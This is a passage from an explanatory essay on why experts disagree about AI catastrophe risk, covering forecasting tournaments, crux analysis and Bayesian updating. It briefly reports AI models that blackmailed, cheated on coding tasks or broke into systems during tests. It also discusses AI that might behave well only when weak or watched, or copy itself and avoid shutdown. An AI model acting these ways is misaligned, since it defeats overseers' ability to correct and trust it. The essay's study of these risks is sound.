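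Believers also pay for messages. Huxiu reports that the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on a campaign for regulation, with advertisements in which a mother talks about her child's suicide. It also describes a video in which the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said she had refused a lobbying group's offer of a high fee to tell viewers that AI would destroy humanity. She said the group wouldn't name its funder and that its script specified which papers to cite and how frightened to look. Her account is hard to check because she didn't identify the group.

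Both sides also spend on elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Leading the Future and its main rival together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost.

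### When a motive counts against a belief

Philosophers call it a debunking argument when someone tries to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Such an argument works only if the cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. For example, the reading on a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is worthless because it would be the same in any weather, but the temperature might still happen to be 20 degrees.

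Elena, an invented example, works for an AI safety charity, and nearly all her friends fear a catastrophe. Frank, also invented, has most of his savings in an AI company and thinks the danger is nonsense. A listener who thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true wants to know how much weight to give Elena's and Frank's opinions, compared with the opinion of an expert who has nothing at stake. The table gives made-up probabilities that each person would hold their opinion, and how likely the listener should then think the claim is, by the standard rules of probability.

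| Opinion | Chance of holding it if the claim is true | Chance of holding it if the claim is false | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena believes the claim | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Frank doubts it | 80% | 99% | 8% |
| The independent expert believes it | 70% | 5% | 61% |
| The independent expert doubts it | 30% | 95% | 3% |

Elena would almost certainly share her friends' belief whether or not it were true, so the listener learns nothing from her opinion and the estimate stays at 10%. Her motives would be evidence against the claim only if she were more likely to believe it when it is false than when it is true. Frank's doubt is nearly as uninformative, and his money is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

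Someone who dismisses every believer as a cult member should therefore return to the estimate of catastrophe's likelihood that the other evidence supports, which may not be close to zero. The same goes for someone who dismisses every sceptic as a paid agent and concludes that catastrophe is likely.

A change of mind against a person's own interests can be very informative. On the same invented numbers, Frank would come to believe the claim 20% of the time if it were true and only 1% of the time if it were false. If he did come to believe it, the listener's estimate should rise from 10% to 69%, which is more than the independent expert's belief would justify. Coxon's resignation is persuasive partly for this reason, since he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. But it is better evidence that he is sincere than that he is right, because he had spent three years among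 people who shared his fear. An employee of a safety charity who resigned after deciding that the danger was small should get the same extra attention.

The test applies to trust in a person, not to the person's arguments. If Frank says an experiment had a flaw, whether he is right doesn't depend on what he has invested. Motives matter more when people can't check the arguments themselves, and on this subject almost nobody can. Motives also affect which arguments people hear. A paid campaign can mislead without saying anything false if it leaves out everything that supports the other side. Viewers who saw Hossenfelder read that script should have ignored how frightened she looked, read the papers it cited, and then looked for relevant papers it left out.

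## What divides informed people who have heard each other out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice had informed people who disagree about AI catastrophe discuss it for weeks. Both times, the two sides hardly changed each other's minds. This suggests that they don't disagree mainly because they listen mostly to their own side.

### The 2022 tournament

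Between June and October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on particular dangers, such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts:

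| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts were more worried than superforecasters about AI, nuclear weapons and biological dangers, and the difference was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Track records don't show which group to believe, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two about equally accurate overall on near-term questions.

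Some readers thought the discussion had been too shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time when they also had a dozen other questions to discuss.

### Eight weeks of discussion

The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

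Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were concerned about AI. The organisers found the concerned group mainly through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

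The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger issue.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

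| Group | Forecast at the start | Forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six credited how governments and the public reacted to AI after GPT-4's release, not anything the sceptics had said.

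The definition was so strict that it would not count AI taking permanent control but leaving half of humanity alive with a working economy. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think that a takeover was more likely to leave survivors. But the strict definition can't explain most of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

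Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

| Possible explanation | What they found |
|---|---|
| The groups had not engaged with or understood each other | Moderate evidence against it |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | It explained little of the gap |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for it |
| They had deeper disagreements that went beyond AI | Visible in the discussions, but not measured |

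Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as its own members did. Both groups listed the number of steps needed for extinction, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence among the sceptics' best arguments. Their lists of the best arguments for concern included rapid progress, the difficulty of aligning AI and companies' incentives to be careless.

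However, the sceptics read a series of essays on the dangers of AI and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, while the concerned participants had no equivalent course in scepticism. The project is therefore stronger evidence that sceptics can keep their views after studying the other side's case than that concerned people can.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their experience of such projects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

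### How informative is a crux?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely each participant's answers implied a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

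The study used two measures of a good crux. The value of information is how much one person can expect to learn from the answer about whether a catastrophe will happen. The value of discrimination is how much two people can expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. A dramatic event scores low on both if nobody thinks it will happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of her two future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present one:

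0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to be so. If she expected her estimate to be lower on average after hearing the answer, she should lower it now.

The next step is to measure her uncertainty. The usual measure is entropy, which for a probability p is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 at a probability of 50%. Her present uncertainty is H(0.25) ≈ 0.811. After the answer, it will be H(0.062) ≈ 0.335 or H(0.297) ≈ 0.878, so on average it will be:

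0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 ≈ 0.769

She can therefore expect the answer to remove about 5% of her uncertainty (0.042 of 0.811). Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. The crux scores only 5% because the answer that would cut her estimate by three quarters is unlikely, and the other would barely change it.

This example is typical of the concerned group. For each participant, Rosenberg and colleagues took the single question whose answer would be expected to remove the most uncertainty. The median expected reduction was 5.3% for concerned participants and 9.5% for sceptics. But people's best questions differed, and no question with an answer by 2030 did that well for a whole group. The table shows the median expected reduction in each group for some of the questions.

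| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the danger? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will the median superforecaster from the tournament put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
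| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A sceptic who trusts superforecasters' judgement could reasonably treat their growing alarm as a sign of new evidence, rather than just following the crowd. But sceptics didn't see changes of mind among alignment researchers the same way, even though a researcher who became less worried would be moving toward the sceptics' view.

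The organisers also asked about a much bigger boom, in which the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. For the concerned group it was the most informative question, worth 8.9% as much as an oracle to the median member, but it was worth almost nothing to the median sceptic, and the answer would probably widen the gap between the groups. Across both groups, ten people thought a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took a boom as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had managed to control it. Resolving the economists' argument about explosive growth would therefore not resolve the disagreement about catastrophe.

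### Why the best shared crux would close only about 5% of the gap

The question most likely to narrow the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that, outside a controlled setting, leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The median pair was a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

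| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22.2%. The gap they can expect after hearing the answer is therefore:

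0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 percentage points

That is about one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used to measure disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

The result is small because Blake's estimate hardly changes. If the testers find the abilities, Yael becomes much more worried and the gap in percentage points grows. The two come closer only if the testers find nothing, because Yael then becomes slightly less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly to the discovery, but they thought it very unlikely. The median sceptic gave it a 1% chance and would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if it happened.

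Very confident people, including confident sceptics, must also expect most evidence to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. For example, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

The 5% figure is an average over what might happen, so a surprising answer could still move someone a long way. The figure also applies to one question at a time, and nobody asked participants how they would react if several surprising things happened together. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that they may have missed better questions. Still, some information would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. If the alignment researchers did not halve their estimates, for example, many concerned participants would become more worried,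 while most sceptics would ignore the result.

People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public had started paying attention. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly AI accidents would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the answer was 17%, which was lower than the group's starting estimate. Some of them presumably realised that such accidents might frighten governments into acting.

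### More agreement about the next thousand years

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

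The sceptics expected the last few percent of tasks to take a long time for AI to master, as they have with self-driving cars. They also thought physical skills would lag behind mental ones, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely. So the main dispute was over the premises about loss of control and means of harm.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the human population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median chance that at least one would happen in each period.

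| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

So the concerned group saw about a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years and the sceptics about a 30% chance. (The figures in each column don't add up to 100% because they are separate medians.)

Widening the list of outcomes did more to bring the groups together than lengthening the period, though the longer period gets most of the attention. At the end of the project, the concerned group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but its estimate for the wider list over the same period was less than five times theirs. The groups were also worried about different items on the list. The concerned group put the chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction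 by 2100 at 12%, compared with the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group (4% against 2%) that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in wellbeing.

Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and most research on forecasting skill covers two years or less. The sceptics' answers are therefore more useful as a description of what they believe than as predictions. Many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high". Despite disagreeing with the concerned group about the odds, that participant would probably have agreed with them about how much priority the risk deserves.

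### Different ideas about what counts as evidence

Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed what they call worldview differences, meaning different assumptions about how the world works and which kinds of evidence to trust. They use "worldview" more loosely than Kahan does. They did not measure hierarchy or individualism, so they can't test whether cultural cognition explains the disagreement.

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely turn out to be right. They wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they worried much. The concerned group put more trust in arguments with several logical steps. They often started from the observation that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and reasoned that humans could die out too once AI was much more capable.

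Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would soon die out, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people could go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

One concerned participant noticed that sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, whereas concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has three items, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The sceptics' method puts the chance of extinction at 12.5%, and the other method puts it at 87.5%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they rest on different assumptions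 about what happens if nobody does anything special, and multiplying the probabilities can't show which assumption is right.

The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and nearly all of one group came from a single forecasting community, so the results can't show how common each way of thinking is. These ways of thinking may also matter less when people have more evidence, since they can predict what a well-tested machine will do without a general rule about slow change.

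### Where arguments part on one podcast

Few experts have 80 hours for a project like this, but many have explained their views in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of interviews, often about science and technology.

The models broke each guest's argument about AI risk into a conclusion and its premises, including some the guest left unstated. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, values, and causal claims.

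On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs, and judged 82% of these to be real contradictions. For those pairs, they used models to search for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other differences. They then compared the types of root disagreement with the types of premise in the arguments.

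| Type | Share of root disagreements | Share of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal claims and forecasts together accounted for about two thirds of the root disagreements, and definitions for a few percent. Speakers mentioned current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively little.

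Pessimists' arguments about AI had slightly more premises than optimists' (an average of 5.85 against 5.47 across all topics), which only weakly supports the complaint that the case for alarm needs an unusually long chain of reasoning.

The models also compared Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence for ever. LeCun argues that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that defences have always followed new technologies. A personal AI assistant, for example, could block manipulative messages from other AI systems the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one would keep a decisive lead.

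Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it that way for a century or more while it changed itself. They would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three roots:

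- Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could many well-behaved AI systems make the failures of a bad one recoverable?
- Does the history of defences catching up apply to disasters from which nobody can recover?

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's conclusions are less opposed than they look. LeCun says people can manage the risk, and Yampolskiy says they can't guarantee permanent safety. They could both be right, since banks and airlines manage serious risks with imperfect software. Yampolskiy's case is strongest on recovery, because a spam filter can miss one message in a thousand and still be good, while a defence against extinction would be useless if it failed once.

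The third root also shows how hard the sorting is. The models labelled it a dispute about facts, but both men could agree on the whole history of technology and still disagree about whether that history applies to superintelligence. If the models often made choices like this, the exact percentages don't mean much, though the broad pattern could still hold.

Koçak and colleagues checked some of the work. Two human reviewers read 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. That is reassuring about the summaries, but identifying where two people's arguments diverge is harder than working out what someone said.

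Relying on a single podcast is a bigger problem. Its guests are not a random sample of experts, and conversations about science and technology naturally produce claims about causes and forecasts. The method also compares only optimists and pessimists about existential risk. A critic who said the risk might be real but wrongful arrests mattered more would not fit neatly on either side. The 11.1% figure for values therefore probably understates their importance in the wider dispute, where the priority premise matters much more.

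Stated reasons may also differ from private ones. A guest who doubts AI catastrophe because he dislikes regulation would probably talk about engineering instead. Koçak and colleagues reply that their language models identified both spoken and unspoken values, and that the adversarial collaboration by Rosenberg and colleagues also found little moral conflict. The first reply depends on the models correctly guessing what people left unsaid. The second is weak because Rosenberg and colleagues mostly asked how likely various events were, which gave moral disagreements little chance to appear.

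The method can find disagreements about values when they are common. They made up about a third of the disagreements when Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions and human relationships. So these guests do seem to have argued mostly about what AI will do and why, and the low figure for values in the existential risk debate is not simply due to the models missing such disagreements.

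### What two rival camps agree on

In April 2025, two widely read and apparently opposite accounts of AI's future appeared. *AI 2027* describes how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses why a middle ground is hard to find. Yet in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*.

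Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. All five co-authors thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that if it arrived within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

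They expected AI to match experts on most existing tests within a few years, but would not be surprised if it still failed at booking a flight in 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033.

They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons on its own. They wanted independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They thought improving AI rapidly in secret could be catastrophic.

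The five rivals could be wrong even where they agree. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks doubtful after the mathematical results of 2026. But their shared policies don't depend on that forecast, because audits and whistleblower protection would be useful whether AI advanced quickly or slowly.

The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed about what happens later. The team's organization, the AI Futures Project, says their biggest disagreement is over whether AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and so overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would also need long experience of the real world, which a laboratory can't supply. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

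At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements in their predictions about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The two teams said they would keep working together on measurements that could show in advance which future was coming.

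## Which disagreements evidence could settle, and whether it has changed minds

A measurement can show which camp is right about AI's future only if the camps expect different results. If both expect AI to pass next year's exams, even an impressive pass won't show which is right.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by today's methods will end up with alien goals and kill everyone once it is strong enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies train chatbots to seem friendly, so a chatbot would seem friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings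 in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office.

Comparing a superintelligence to a colleague with cookies isn't quite fair, because people have long experience of such colleagues and none of superintelligence. But if both theories predict that chatbots will be friendly, their friendliness doesn't support either theory.

Bad behaviour by AI models raises the same problem. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. They think these cases fit "alien drives" better than the theory that AI is easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans blackmail and cheat too. The cases count against the theory that AI is easy to make nice, but they don't distinguish alien motives from human vices.

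### Why the same evidence can widen a gap

The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times likelier it is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update on it, a person multiplies their odds by that number. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance (odds of 1 to 999) and a believer gives it 20% (1 to 4). Then something happens that both consider five times likelier if a catastrophe is coming:

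Sceptic: 1/999 × 5 = 5/999, which is a probability of 5/1,004 ≈ 0.5%

Believer: 1/4 × 5 = 5/4, which is a probability of 5/9 ≈ 56%

The believer first put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and the sceptic put it at 0.1%. They saw the same evidence and both reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to 55. To move from 0.1% to 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, because odds of 1 to 4 are about 250 times odds of 1 to 999.

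Several weaker pieces of evidence could have the same effect if they were independent. The table shows the effect of adding more pieces, each five times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Believer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 56% | 55 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 86% | 84 |
| 3 | 11% | 97% | 86 |
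| 4 | 38% | 99% | 61 |
| 5 | 76% | 99.9% | 24 |

After three pieces of evidence, the sceptic's estimate has risen more than a hundredfold. An onlooker might still accuse the sceptic of ignoring the evidence, because the two people's estimates are further apart than ever.

By contrast, evidence against catastrophe would narrow the gap immediately. A single piece of evidence five times more likely if no catastrophe is coming than if one is would lower the believer's estimate from 20% to about 5% and the sceptic's from 0.1% to 0.02%, leaving them about five points apart.

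This assumes that the two agree on the number five, which they often don't. When AI models broke into real systems during tests, a worried person could say such accidents were five times as likely in a world where AI will escape control as in one where it won't. A sceptic could say that careless testing would make them equally likely in both. The sceptic would then multiply by one, so the accidents would change only the worried person's estimate. Both sides can best guard against this by writing down beforehand how likely they think the event is on each view, so that neither can choose the number afterwards.

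### Finding questions worth asking

The answers to popular questions about AI would mostly be poor evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking them for plausible events that would greatly change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the responses into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then made the forecasts needed to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much uncertainty its answer would be expected to remove.

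The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It scored 6.3% of an oracle's value. The next best question, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, homes or jobs by 2030. The best of the popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28%, and a well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

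Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether anyone had aligned an advanced system. The ranking is only a rough guide because few people took part and some of their forecasts took a minute or less.

Even when two people make quite different forecasts, the outcome may be only modest evidence about which of them to trust. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, one of the three critics from Mechanize. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1 (50 ÷ 20) if this happens, and Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1 (80 ÷ 50) if it doesn't. An onlooker who trusted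 both equally at first, and took Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, would end up about 71% confident in Kokotajlo if it happened, or 62% confident in Erdil if it didn't.

Vague wording can spoil a better test. *Prioritizing risks from AI* describes a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 85%.

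Another group of experts sounds much calmer. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys specialists in computing, economics and policy for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If it happened at all, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives only about a 16% chance by 2031.

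By then, one group might look clearly wrong. But the 18 risks overlap, so the true combined figure could be far below 85%. The Delphi study also counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts." Almost any bad year could meet that last criterion, so the comparison will be fair only if someone decides now what would count.

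### The main disputes and what would bear on them

The table lists the main disputes. Its dates come mostly from the forecasts just described and from the adversarial collaboration.

| Dispute | Kind | Observation that would bear on it | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon surpass every human expert? | Empirical | An intelligence explosion produces such AI | By the end of 2028 |
| Does AGI exist yet? | Partly definitional | Most members of a panel agree that a system meets a written definition | Median expert's date: 2050 |
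| Can AI act effectively in unfamiliar or physical settings? | Empirical | AI can beat any game on the Steam store, and robots fold laundry at about human speed | End of 2027, on Erdil's forecast |
| Can AI escape people's control? | Empirical | Testers find that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting | End of 2030 |
| Can AI do great harm despite defences? | Empirical | One AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | About a 31% chance by 2035 |
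| Will AI transform the economy? | Empirical | Rich countries grow far faster than their recent 2% a year | 2030 to 2050 |
| Do machines truly understand? Would God let them end humanity? | Metaphysical | None | None |
| Should this danger come before present harms? | Evaluative | None directly, though proof that safety work lowers the risk would help | None |
| Will AI kill or permanently disempower humanity? | Empirical | The catastrophe itself | Unknown |

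The row on AGI shows one way to handle a dispute about what a word means. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed.

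The method turns an argument about a definition into a prediction about a vote, but panellists then have to predict one another as well as the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has already corrected its report of an early question after a critic showed that it had mishandled this kind of framing, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

The 2022 tournament's organisers used a simpler rule, asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, which is very weak evidence against the experts.

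### When the decisive observation is the catastrophe

The disagreement in the last row of the table is the hardest to settle with evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time before AI can overpower humanity, when people can still correct it, and the time after, when they can't. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods "need to work after the gap, on the first try". On this view, the experiment that would settle the dispute is to use the methods on an AI that can overpower humanity, and nobody would survive if they failed.

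Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point out that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, yet it is too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, when it can resist control only in some circumstances and people can learn from what goes wrong. They also say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

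Barnett and colleagues are right that the middle stage could teach people a lot, but it would teach them less if AI systems behaved well only while they were weak or when they suspected a test. Researchers could partly check this by correcting a fault in one model, applying the same correction to its more capable successors, and recording how often it keeps working. If corrections usually failed as models improved, that would be evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view long before a catastrophe, whereas corrections that usually held would support Barnett and colleagues. Nobody could safely test the final step, from AI that people can still overpower to AI that they can't.

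A claim can be hard to test and still be true, but someone who can't test it should hesitate to be nearly certain of it, whether it predicts catastrophe or safety.

Quiet years are weak evidence too. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. If someone with exactly those views saw 2030 pass safely, their estimate for 2100 should fall only to about 4.7%:

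(5 − 0.3) ÷ (100 − 0.3) ≈ 4.7%

People who expect disaster soon take a bigger risk with their reputations. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If the year passed without it, the evidence would favor someone who had given it a 2% chance over Christiano by only about 1.5 to 1 (98 ÷ 67). Five such failures in a row would raise that to about seven to one. If companies did slow down, as Christiano wants, the forecast would not be tested.

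### Forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
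| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The experts' real advantage is much smaller, because the results all stem from rapid improvement in language models and so aren't independent.

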